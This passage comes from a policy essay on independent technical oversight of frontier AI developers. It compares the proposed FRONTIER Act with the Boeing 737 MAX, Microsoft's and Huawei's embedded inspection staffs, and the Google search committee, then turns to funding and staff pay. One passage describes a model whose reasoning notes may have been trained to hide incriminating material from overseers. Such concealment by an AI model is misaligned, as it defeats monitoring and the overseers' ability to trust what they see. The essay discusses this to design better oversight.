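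*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) goes further, proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, so that companies couldn't choose their own. It argues that Congress should rely more on outside auditors under government supervision because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. The White House's interest in CAISSI supports this worry. But private verifiers would also be exposed to political pressure. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the official who can revoke their licenses, and can decide on an emergency order without the under secretary's agreement.

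The FRONTIER Act hasn't become law. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026, as part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models during testing (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). OpenAI has endorsed the bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*), but in September LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By the middle of that month, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress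 ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Even after the act passed, a developer might have no verifier for 18 months or more, because the under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules and developers would have up to a year from the first suitable license to hire a verifier. The act would also block state rules on the same subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as laws this clause is aimed at, so New York could hire engineers for its new office and then lose much of the work it hired them for.

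### What the FAA no longer saw

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known example of the risks of delegating technical oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long allowed manufacturers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Airline travel had also become extremely safe under this system.

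A change to the system weakened the FAA's control. The agency used to appoint individual engineers at Boeing, who dealt with it directly. Under a newer arrangement, which Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose the engineers, and they reported to Boeing managers. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people supervised about 1,500 of them. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and eventually 79, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

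The new plane had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed maneuvers. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times as much as before. MCAS relied on a single sensor. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements didn't. The pilots' manuals didn't mention MCAS. Bad sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

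The House transportation committee's report of September 2020 used the term "conflicted representation" for the position of Boeing employees who were authorized to represent the FAA at the company. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. The committee found that several of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test and that none of them told the agency.

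Employing engineers didn't guarantee that the FAA would listen to them. The committee also criticized the agency's managers for sometimes siding with Boeing against their own specialists. For example, the managers accepted Boeing's design for the MAX's rudder cable although FAA engineers thought debris from a broken engine could cut the cable.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each person a manufacturer picks to act on the FAA's behalf, and gave those people a direct line to FAA advisers. Supervisors who interfere with their work can face fines. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates work on a new and critical design feature, it must examine the assumptions about how pilots will respond. These reforms helped, but in February 2024 an expert panel that Congress had required found that Boeing managers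 could still retaliate against the employees who act for the FAA through decisions about pay and layoffs, though there were fewer opportunities to do so.

AI verifiers would be better protected than Boeing's engineers because they would work for a separate organization. But the regulator could end up in the FAA's position. The FRONTIER Act lets the government obtain the verifier's full report and supporting materials on request and order another assessment to reproduce a finding, but the verification rules don't give the government's own engineers a routine right to run the model. If the verifier misunderstood a new capability, officials might have no evidence that would reveal the mistake.

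### How many engineers the regulator still needs

A regulator needs fewer staff to check verifiers' work than to do that work itself. If five developers each received two reports a year, a staff of 20 could spend two person-years on each report. They wouldn't need to redo everything. Suppose they checked one finding in ten, chosen at random, and always spotted a false one. A verifier that got five findings wrong in a report would have a 41 percent chance of being caught on the first report (1 − 0.9⁵), and an 88 percent chance of being caught within two years, after four such reports.

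Random checks cover only what is in the report. They would not have caught the MCAS problem, because the relevant people at the FAA didn't know there was anything to check. The regulator's engineers also need to examine some part of the company directly, without the verifier choosing which part. They could ask for a list of every change to a model's training or safeguards since the last report, pick a few, and talk to the people who made them. The law should give the engineers the right to do this, because a company that has already let in one set of examiners is unlikely to let in a second voluntarily.

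Germer (2026) criticized the bill on related grounds in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, arguing that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The bill requires companies and verifiers to keep their reports and supporting materials for at least five years. That preserves what the verifier collected but doesn't ensure that the company logged the decision.

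### Appropriations, fees and levies

Legislatures fund most regulators from taxes and can cut the money for any reason. The companies that the staff examine don't pay their salaries, but the staff depend on politicians, who may like the companies or want to avoid controversy. The American center's funding is both small and uncertain. FedScoop reported that the president's science adviser supported giving it more resources, but Congress decides whether it gets them. The center has also relied on a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which is a poor way to pay staff it hopes to keep.

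Fees for a particular service avoid the annual vote, but the agency may come to depend on pleasing those who pay. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated American savings banks, was funded by fees from the banks it supervised. Some lenders could choose their regulator, and Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to the office in 2007. Washington Mutual, which paid more than a tenth of the office's fees, collapsed in 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the office two years later. Voluntary fees have the same flaw, so under the clearinghouse proposal, which uses an opt-in fee, companies would need a strong incentive to join, such as making accredited audits a condition of government contracts.

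Companies can also use fees to influence a regulator by negotiating what it does with the money. Drug makers pay much of the cost of reviewing new medicines in the United States. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the Food and Drug Administration negotiates review deadlines with the industry. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than other drugs. The agency disputed their data. The fees did let the agency hire many more reviewers and clear a long backlog, which probably helped patients. An AI company would surely want a deadline in return for its money, and a regulator should resist promising one that it can meet only by skipping tests.

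The fee in the FRONTIER Act covers only the cost of registering developers, so the engineers who license verifiers and check their work would still depend on an appropriation.

The best of these arrangements is probably a levy that every large developer must pay under a formula in the law. IFP's $84 million, split equally among five developers, would cost each one $16.8 million a year. That is about 0.5% of what a developer just large enough to need a verifier would spend on AI in an average year. If one of the five left the market, the other four would each pay $21 million, so the agency would lose no money by having been strict with the one that left. New York's financial regulator already recovers its costs in roughly this way from the banks and insurers it supervises.

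Levies aren't safe from politics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve so that it doesn't have to ask Congress each year, but in 2025 Congress cut the maximum it could draw by nearly half. A legislature can always change its own law, though that is harder to do quietly than leaving a small agency out of a spending bill. An agency with a year's money in reserve would at least have time to finish the examinations it had started.

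## Engineers paid by the company they check: Microsoft and Huawei

Under a levy, a public agency collects the company's money and pays the engineers. Microsoft and Huawei paid more directly. From 2003 to 2011, Microsoft paid for a committee that examined Windows for the US government and a group of states. From 2010, Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, employed engineers in Britain to look for security flaws in its products. Both staffs reported faults that the companies would surely have preferred to keep quiet, then waited years for the companies to fix them.

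### How Microsoft's committee worked

American courts had found that Microsoft illegally protected its monopoly in personal computer operating systems. The judgment that settled the case in November 2002 required Microsoft to let computer makers and users replace its browser and media player with competitors' products. Microsoft also had to license its communications protocols, the rules by which Windows computers exchange data with Microsoft's servers, so that competitors could build servers that worked with Windows. A judge can't easily tell whether a description of a protocol is complete, so the judgment created a Technical Committee of three software experts.

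The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) set up a three-member committee. The government side chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Each side could object to the other's choice only over qualifications or conflicts of interest. Nobody could serve who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor within the past year, and members couldn't work for any of them for two years afterwards. A term lasted 30 months, after which whoever had chosen a member could renew or replace that person. Microsoft's pick couldn't block anything alone, because the committee settled disagreements by majority vote and then presented a single position.

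Microsoft paid the committee's members on terms that the government side approved, and paid for whatever staff the committee reasonably needed. If Microsoft thought a bill was too high, it had to prove that to the court, and it normally had to cover the committee's legal costs even if it won.

The committee had an office on Microsoft's campus, a main office with a test lab in nearby Bellevue, and a third office in Palo Alto. Its engineers could interview any employee, copy any document, use any system that employees used, and study the source code. In return, they signed confidentiality agreements and made no public statements. They could share what they learned only with Microsoft, the government side and the court.

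The committee sent the government side a written report every six months and had to notify it immediately of any suspected violation. In practice the two talked almost daily, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2003). This was the first of many joint reports to the judge, in which government lawyers wrote one part and Microsoft another. The joint reports were public, so outsiders could read about the committee's findings even though its members couldn't discuss them.

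The judgment also barred the use of the committee's work as evidence in an enforcement proceeding, and its members couldn't testify. To prove a violation, the government would have had to establish the facts again with other experts. Microsoft's engineers probably spoke more freely as a result, but the committee's findings were less of a threat.

### What the committee found

Ten technical writers had spent nine months producing Microsoft's first description of the protocols, which ran to more than 5,000 pages. To test it, the committee's engineers wrote simple server programs on non-Microsoft machines, using only the documentation and other material available to licensees, and checked whether the programs could communicate with Windows. If a program failed even though the engineers had followed the documentation, the documentation was incomplete or wrong. The engineers could therefore detect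 omissions without knowing beforehand what Microsoft had left out.

The work required more people than the committee had. In the *Joint Status Report* of January 2005, the government said that the committee intended to hire up to 20 more engineers. By June it had hired 12 people, nine of them design engineers, and Microsoft had funded the larger budget, according to that month's *Joint Status Report*. The committee and its staff numbered 40 by 2006, according to *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

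The engineers had found about 200 problems by June 2005, of which a little over 60 were closed. The early rules gave Microsoft seven days to address a high-priority problem and 17 for a medium one. In February 2006 the two sides replaced these limits with a 60-day deadline for problems that were holding up the committee's work. According to the *Joint Status Report* of May 2006, Microsoft then proposed fixes for 58 of the urgent problems, but the committee found that only five fully worked. Microsoft put senior engineers on the job, and about two-thirds of a later batch of 37 fixes appeared to work.

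Between mid-March and May 8, 2006, the committee reported 231 new problems in the documentation and Microsoft closed 124, so the number outstanding rose from 307 to 414. Robert Muglia, the senior vice president whom Microsoft had asked to investigate, concluded that fixing problems one at a time was unlikely to produce satisfactory documents in the foreseeable future. Microsoft agreed to rewrite large parts of them. More than 210 employees and contractors were working on the documentation that May, and 800 by late 2008, according to Arnao and colleagues.

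The judgment was due to expire in November 2007, before anyone could finish the rewrite. Microsoft agreed to extend the part on protocols, and the committee with it, for two years. The government said it wasn't accusing Microsoft of willful violations and only wanted the licensing program to run for as long as the court had intended. In 2008 the committee found that the rewrite left out parts of protocols that the older documents had covered, as the US Department of Justice (2008) told the court. The following year the Department expected thousands of problems to remain even once the documents were substantially complete, and asked for another extension. Oversight ended in May 2011.

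Much of the delay arose because Microsoft had never systematically documented the protocols, and some of the engineers who understood them had left. Microsoft eventually began documenting new protocols while designing them. An AI company that doesn't record why it changed a safeguard will have the same trouble when an overseer asks about the change two years later.

Microsoft resolved smaller faults faster. In 2005, for example, the committee noticed that parts of Windows still displayed Internet Explorer's icon after a user chose another browser, and Microsoft agreed to change it. The committee also tested Windows Vista and Internet Explorer 7 before their release, when changes were still easy to make.

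It's less clear how much all this helped competition. By May 2006, 26 companies had taken a license under the main program, and 12 were selling products on which they would normally owe royalties. That is a modest result for a provision the court had called the most forward-looking in its remedy, though companies in 2003 had good reason to wait before building on those 5,000 pages.

### Huawei staff with British security clearances

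BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, began buying Huawei equipment in the mid-2000s. British officials worried that China could use the equipment to spy on Britain or disrupt its communications. Under an arrangement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010. Its engineers examined the source code and hardware of products that British operators used. The engineers worked for a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, but the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021) identifies Huawei as that company's indirect parent.

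The centre had between 30 and 40 staff in the late 2010s, about as many as Microsoft's committee. Huawei paid the centre's staff, but they had to hold Developed Vetting, the clearance Britain requires for regular access to top-secret material, so the British state investigated their finances and private lives. The clearances gave the government some confidence that the engineers weren't working for China, and let its own specialists discuss threats with them.

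Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticized the arrangement in June 2013. Its members had assumed that Huawei funded the centre but that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, ran it. They were alarmed to learn that Huawei employees vouched for Huawei's products. They thought a company policing itself was highly unlikely to give the country enough assurance, or to be seen as giving it, and they wanted GCHQ to supply the staff.

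The National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, reviewed the centre later that year and decided against a takeover. He reasoned that its engineers needed full access to Huawei's code and developers, which they got more easily as employees. Instead, GCHQ would take the lead in choosing the centre's senior staff, and a new board would supervise the centre. The board started work in 2014, chaired first by GCHQ's head of cybersecurity and later by the chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which became part of GCHQ in 2016. Other members came from government departments, telecoms operators and Huawei, which also held the deputy chair's seat.

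Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. Its security-cleared auditors looked at ways headquarters might apply pressure, such as budgets, hiring, purchasing, the choice of products to evaluate, and the writing of reports. They found no major concern in the audit published in 2020, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*. Such an audit can establish that nobody at headquarters edited a report, but it is less good at detecting an engineer who goes easy on a product without being asked.

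### What "limited assurance" meant

The board's main job was to tell the National Security Adviser whether the arrangement was keeping the risks under control. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board concluded that the centre had provided assurance that the risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* (2018), it could give "only limited assurance".

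The centre had done the work that the NCSC required, though the phrase sounds like a mild criticism of it. Computer Weekly's *UK alerted to potential cyber risks of Huawei equipment* reported that the board thought the centre's capability had improved. The board would no longer vouch for the equipment because good inspectors had found problems that inspection couldn't solve. It wasn't accusing Huawei of building in back doors, and in 2019 it said that it didn't believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects, as Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post.

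Huawei's build process undermined the whole inspection. A build process turns the source code that programmers write into the software that a machine runs. If the process is orderly, an inspector can repeat it and get the same software. Huawei's wasn't, so the centre couldn't confirm that the code it had studied in Banbury was the code running in British networks. Some equipment also relied on another supplier's old operating system, for which support was due to end in 2020.

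By 2019 the board could describe Huawei's poor engineering in detail. The software for one 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. When someone finds a flaw in such a library, a company has to update every copy, and with 70 copies it is likely to miss one. A later version of the same software had only six, which showed that Huawei could improve. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018.

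The board's sixth report, in 2020, described a flaw of "national significance" in broadband equipment already in use, according to Converge Digest. Huawei's repair introduced another major fault. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but TechRadar's *UK security experts criticise Huawei practices again* reported that the board saw only "limited progress" on its earlier concerns. In 2021 the board again gave only limited assurance, and it found no overall improvement in software quality during 2020.

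These reports also cast some doubt on the earlier ones. Some of the OpenSSL code dated from the mid-2000s, so it was probably already in Huawei's products when the board gave its full assurance in 2016. The centre presumably got better at finding problems. An overseer with a new staff should therefore expect the first favorable reports to be less reliable than later ones.

### Comparing the two staffs

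The table applies the four tests of independence to both.

| | Microsoft's committee | Huawei's centre |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires | Government side and Microsoft choose one member each, and those two choose the third; the committee hires staff with the government's approval | Huawei's subsidiary; from 2014 GCHQ leads on senior posts, and the state must clear everyone |
| Who pays | Microsoft, on terms the government approves | Huawei |
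| Who directs | The committee, by majority vote | The centre's managers, on technical work the NCSC requires |
| Who can dismiss | Whoever chose a member can replace that person after 30 months, or sooner if the US government finds a lack of diligence | Huawei as employer; the state can also end a job by withdrawing the clearance |

Microsoft's committee comes close to passing. Microsoft supplied the money but couldn't set the amount. Huawei's centre fails on pay and largely on hiring and dismissal, yet its findings were at least as damaging to Huawei as the committee's were to Microsoft.

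The engineers in Banbury had no product to launch, unlike the Boeing employees who didn't tell the FAA about the 737 MAX simulator test. A government-led board read their findings, auditors checked whether headquarters had interfered, and anyone could read a summary. If the engineers had hidden a serious flaw and GCHQ had then found it, they could have lost their clearances and therefore their jobs.

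Huawei also had its own reason to tolerate critical findings. It had opened the centre to reassure a government that could exclude it from the market, and a centre that never found problems would not have done that. Microsoft had to tolerate them because a court had ordered the committee's creation and could hold the company in contempt.

I don't think anyone can say which of these protections mattered most, because the two staffs had nearly all of them at once. Experiments with other auditors suggest that the source of their pay affects what they report, so it would be rash to conclude from Banbury that who pays doesn't matter. It is safer to conclude that if an AI company's money must pay for the staff, the overseer needs all the other protections. The assessors embedded at OpenAI, for example, have an outside employer, which the Banbury engineers lacked, but they have no public board that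 receives their findings and can act on them.

### Years of findings, few repairs

Neither staff could order a repair or penalise the company for delay, so enforcement depended on others. Microsoft's committee could recommend a repair, and the government could ask the judge for help. The Huawei centre could tell operators about a flaw, and the board could tell the National Security Adviser.

In 2006, the government's lawyers found one good way to penalize delay. Companies that had licensed Microsoft's protocols would owe no royalties until the documentation was substantially complete. Microsoft therefore lost a little money every quarter it was late, without anyone having to prove a violation first. The royalties were small by Microsoft's standards, so the measure probably helped the licensees more than it sped up the work. An AI overseer could impose a stiffer penalty, for instance by allowing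 a model only for a limited group of customers until the staff confirm a repair.

Britain eventually imposed a much stronger sanction, a ban on Huawei equipment in 5G networks, but the centre's findings were not the main reason. In January 2020, after two reports that gave only limited assurance, the government still decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks. It changed its mind in July, when new American sanctions threatened Huawei's supply of chips and the NCSC could no longer be confident of managing the risks. Operators then had to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of that year and remove what they had by the end of 2027. The centre's reports made the decision easier to defend. The government may not have acted sooner because it didn't trust them enough, or because it decided, reasonably enough, that poor software from a supplier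 it watched closely was an acceptable risk.

Both companies also needed to change how they worked, which inspectors can't do for them. By late 2008 Microsoft had about 20 times as many people writing documents as the committee and its staff had in 2006, and still hadn't finished them, so finding more faults would not have helped much.

AI companies release new models every few months, so a repair that takes three years comes too late for an overseer judging a particular release. But staff can easily check for the AI equivalent of the unrepeatable build, a mismatch between the model they examined and the one customers use. They can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the file that holds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and compare it with the fingerprint of the file on the machines that serve customers. The fingerprints will differ if even one number does. Staff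 would have to check the filters and standing instructions separately, since a company can change those without changing the weights.

### The Google search committee

The newest committee of this kind oversees Google. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. His final judgment of December 2025 requires Google to share some search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results and ads. Google pays a five-member Technical Committee that helps the government plaintiffs enforce the judgment. PYMNTS reported that members will have access to source code and algorithms under confidentiality rules.

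The Justice Department chose Tammy Savage to chair the committee, a coalition of states led by Colorado chose Gerry Campbell, and Google chose John Abowd. These three picked Dirk Bergemann, a Yale professor, and CJ Saretto, a technology executive, and Judge Mehta approved both, according to Courthouse News in *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*. Google argued that the committee posts should be part-time, with pay closer to that of the expert witnesses in the case, according to PYMNTS.

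Setting up the committee has been slow. The judge appointed the first three members on January 21, 2026, but they couldn't start properly until March 30 because the parties were still negotiating agreements on services, confidentiality and liability. On April 2 the government sent Google the committee's request for advice on security standards and an interview with someone who knew the subject. By May 4 Google hadn't named anyone for the interview, according to the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026). The agreement on access to source code was still a draft. Google paid the committee's first invoices in just under three weeks.

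Both sides have appealed, and Legal Tech Monitor's *Google, DOJ Appeal Remedies Decision as US Judge Hires Technical Committee* (2026) noted that the committee would work in the meantime. In June Mehta said that Google deserved more information about the committee, as May (2026) reported in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*. The government had told him in the spring that competitors would get data no earlier than late fall 2026 or early winter 2027.

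Arnao and colleagues want the committee to have a predictable annual budget, a presence at Google's offices and its own testing tools, much as Microsoft's committee had. They also want it to test Google's compliance measures before Google adopts them. Some of the contributors work for DuckDuckGo and adMarketplace, which have a commercial interest in strict enforcement, but the Microsoft record supports most of the proposals.

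The court allowed one year of the six-year judgment for setting up. An AI company could release several models in a year, so its overseer should have the confidentiality terms, the security plan and the agreement on access to code and weights signed before the first engineer arrives.

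## Recruiting and pay

Most of the people an overseer would want to hire could earn several times as much at an AI company. In 2025 OpenAI gave its employees an average of $1.5 million each in stock (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). An American regulator that hires on the main federal pay scale can offer at most $197,200 a year. Few public agencies can close that gap, but a company's board could, because its technical staff can be small.

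### What the engineers need to know

Most of the work in running an evaluation is getting the model to perform as well as it can. An evaluator who words a task badly or gives the model the wrong tools will record a low score and may wrongly conclude that the model can't do something dangerous.

Someone also has to read the training code and logs. Test results alone can't explain why GPT-6 Astra's notes contained less incriminating material than its predecessor's. If OpenAI's training had penalized incriminating notes, clean notes would be weak evidence of good behavior. An engineer could check the code for such a penalty.

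A security engineer can check whether a test environment is isolated. OpenAI's wasn't before the Hugging Face attack. A statistician can tell the directors how strong the evidence from a test is. If one model misbehaves in 6 of 100 test runs and its successor in 3, a manager could honestly say the rate had halved, but two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about four times in ten. Someone also has to write up the findings so that a director who runs a drug company can understand them in twenty minutes.

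Few people can do all of these jobs, and the UK's AI Security Institute recruits for them separately. In the summer of 2026 it advertised for people to study what goes on inside models (*Research Engineer/Research Scientist*) and for security specialists (*Frontier Research Engineer, Security*). A team of 15 might have five people on evaluations, three on training code, three on security, two statisticians, an editor, and a head who has run a research team.

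Most of the technical staff should be senior. Between 1992 and 2008, the US Securities and Exchange Commission received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment business, which was a fraud of tens of billions of dollars. The commission's inspector general reported in 2009 that it had sent examiners and investigators several times, but that many of them were inexperienced. They caught Madoff in contradictions but accepted his explanations, and they never checked his trades with an independent third party. A larger team with as little experience would probably have accepted his explanations too.

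Senior engineers also get better answers. The Pentagon's testing office lost standing when it lost its senior deputies, and an AI company's chief scientist may not answer a recent graduate's question with much care. But Enthoven's young analysts, with McNamara's support, discredited the figure of 175 Soviet divisions. Some checks need only arithmetic and persistence, so four or five of the 15 could be near the start of their careers.

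### What companies pay

OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 employees in 2025, and its accounts show an average salary of about £794,000, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). With shares and benefits, each employee cost about £2.3 million on average. These averages cover sales staff as well as researchers. One-time bonuses may have raised them, since OpenAI gave some researchers and engineers several million dollars each that summer, according to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper.

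OpenAI's pay is high even for the technology industry. Adjusted for inflation, its average stock award across about 4,000 employees was seven times Google's average in 2003, the year before Google went public (TechSpot).

At Anthropic the more important number is the value of what employees already own. When the company went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, its 5,300 employees held stock and options worth about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). A few hundred early employees pull that average up. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million, so the typical employee probably has closer to $10 million than to $44 million.

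A recruit who leaves an AI company generally keeps the shares that have vested, meaning those already earned, but gives up unvested shares and any future awards. An engineer who joined Anthropic early may be easier to hire than one who joined last year, because the early one has had several years to build up vested shares and can afford a pay cut.

### What governments pay

The General Schedule, the US government's main pay scale, has 15 grades. Grade 15 pays $126,384 to $164,301 a year before an addition for the local cost of labor, according to NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026). The whole scale rose by 1 percent in January, according to *Salary Table 2026-GS* (2026) from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency. Pay including the local addition cannot exceed $197,200, which is level IV of the scale for senior political appointees in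 OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026).

Experienced people reach that ceiling before the top step of the grade. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees nuclear power plants, has its own version of the scale. Its *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), which covers the Dallas area, lists $197,200 for the last three of the ten steps in grade 15. The Commerce Department, which houses the US testing center, uses pay bands instead of grades, but the top band in its *Standard Pay Tables* (2026) ends at the same figure.

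| Posts | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| US General Schedule, highest possible | $197,200 |
| US senior-level and scientific posts | $151,661 to $228,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical posts | £65,000 to £145,000 |
| European AI Office, technology specialists on contract | From roughly €50,000, before allowances |
| European AI Office, lead scientific adviser | About €160,000 to €180,000 |

The range for American scientific posts comes from OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026). An agency may pay up to $228,000 if OPM has certified its performance appraisal system; otherwise the maximum is $209,600. The European AI Office hired its technology specialists in function group IV, the highest group for contract staff, and advertised the adviser's post at grade AD13. Its employees pay a European Union tax instead of national income tax, and many who move to Brussels get an extra 16 percent,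 so they take home more than the table suggests.

Britain has stretched its civil service pay scale the furthest. The AI Security Institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to the ordinary civil service salary and tells applicants that the allowance is part of their pay. At its second-highest level, the institute pays at least £125,000, made up of a £68,770 salary and an allowance of at least £56,230. The employer also contributes nearly 29 percent of the base salary to a pension. By comparison, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered £57,000 to £62,000 in autumn 2026 for a research engineer in national security.

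### Ways round ordinary public pay

American bank regulators have set their own pay since 1989, when Congress exempted them from the General Schedule after the savings and loan crisis. Their senior specialists can earn $250,000 or more. The Securities and Exchange Commission got the same freedom in 2002, after about a third of its staff had left between 1998 and 2000. Fewer people left afterwards, although the dot-com collapse must have helped by making private jobs scarcer. Better pay didn't make the agency good at its job, and it failed to catch Bernard Madoff's fraud before the scheme collapsed in 2008. Higher pay is still the most dependable of these remedies, because it applies to everyone and doesn't expire.

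An agency can also ask OPM for critical-position pay for a post that needs extremely rare expertise. The usual ceiling is $253,100, about $56,000 above the General Schedule's, and the paperwork is heavy for a raise of that size. Paying more than $253,100 requires the president's written approval. The law allows 800 such posts across the government, and agencies have filled only a small fraction of them.

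Direct hiring reduces delays. Federal agencies took 101 days on average to hire someone in fiscal 2023, and an AI company may release a new model in that time. In December 2023 the Office of Personnel Management authorized direct hiring for several kinds of AI job, which lets agencies skip the usual rating and ranking of applicants. The White House counted more than 250 AI hires by October 2024. But agencies may also lose new employees quickly, because they have little job protection in their first year or two. In February 2025 the Trump administration began dismissing such employees throughout the government.

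DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has relied on fixed terms for decades. Its program managers usually stay three to five years, and about a quarter leave each year. That suits people who want to run a large project and then go back to a university or a company. A technical staff could also use fixed terms, with some longer appointments like OTA's.

Hiring experts by the day is less attractive. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the testing center's parent agency, can pay a consultant at most $629.84 a day under its ordinary pay table. NIST suggests starting at the bottom of the range and paying more only if documents show what the person earns elsewhere. The maximum is less than a sixth of the average daily salary at OpenAI's British subsidiary, not counting any shares.

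Secondment is the simplest way to pay staff more than the salary ceiling allows. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a university or an approved nonprofit can lend an employee to a federal agency for two years, with an extension to four. The lender can keep paying the person's normal salary, and the agency reimburses it. The National Science Foundation uses many people on these terms, and its inspector general calculated in 2013 that each one cost about $36,000 a year more than a permanent employee. Companies can't lend staff under this law, which excludes some of the best-qualified engineers and also those with the worst conflicts of interest.

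### Tech Force

The US Tech Force, the newest American hiring drive, admits people from companies. The Office of Personnel Management launched it in December 2025 to recruit technologists for agencies throughout the government. It aimed to hire 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for two years each, and about 30 companies signed up as partners, according to Nextgov's *Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). The advertised pay was $150,000 to $200,000, according to AllMind AI, a financial news aggregator.

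OPM finds the recruits, but each agency has to hire and pay them from its own budget. LawAI's *US Tech Force*, an analysis from a legal research institute, expected that split to slow hiring. It suggested that Congress give agencies money to hire the recruits and that OPM match people to agencies so the agencies don't compete for the same few. Even free advertising would have helped the testing center, but with $10 million to spend, it could not have afforded many of the recruits.

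Managers from the partner companies can also join temporarily, but employees who leave a company normally forfeit their unvested stock. In March 2026 the Justice Department concluded that people joining the government may keep that stock in some circumstances, as Nextgov's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reported. The department reasoned that ethics laws shouldn't make it needlessly hard to recruit qualified people, according to MeriTalk.

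The opinion concerned a law against outside pay for government work. A separate criminal law still bars officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, including through stock. So a Tech Force engineer could keep shares in an AI company while modernizing the tax agency's computers, but could not lawfully help a regulator test that company's models. *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, would not rule out the risk of conflicts. In August the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington alleged that Kupor had such a conflict himself. Its *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor's financial conflicts of interest* (2026) asked an inspector general to investigate whether he had promoted a Tech Force partner in which he had a stake.

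### The cost of fifteen people

A board that employed 15 people at a full cost of $1.5 million each and spent $30 million a year on computing would need $52.5 million a year. That is about 0.1 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which was $50 billion at the end of November 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Annualized revenue is a projection, and OpenAI loses money, but the staff budget is also small relative to its losses. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter, which is about $52.5 million every nine hours.

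The $1.5 million figure is an assumption, and the British accounts suggest it is low. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, OpenAI's average employee in Britain cost about $3 million, which also makes the $2 million assumed earlier for the OpenAI Foundation's engineers look less generous. The table gives several estimates of the same team's cost. The government rows use the top salary in each case and assume that benefits and other employment costs add a third.

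| Pay basis | Cost per person | 15 people | With $30 million of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | $1.5 million | $22.5 million | $52.5 million |
| Average at OpenAI's British subsidiary | $3 million | $45 million | $75 million |
| US critical-position pay, usual ceiling | $337,000 | $5.1 million | $35.1 million |
| US General Schedule, highest possible | $263,000 | $3.9 million | $33.9 million |
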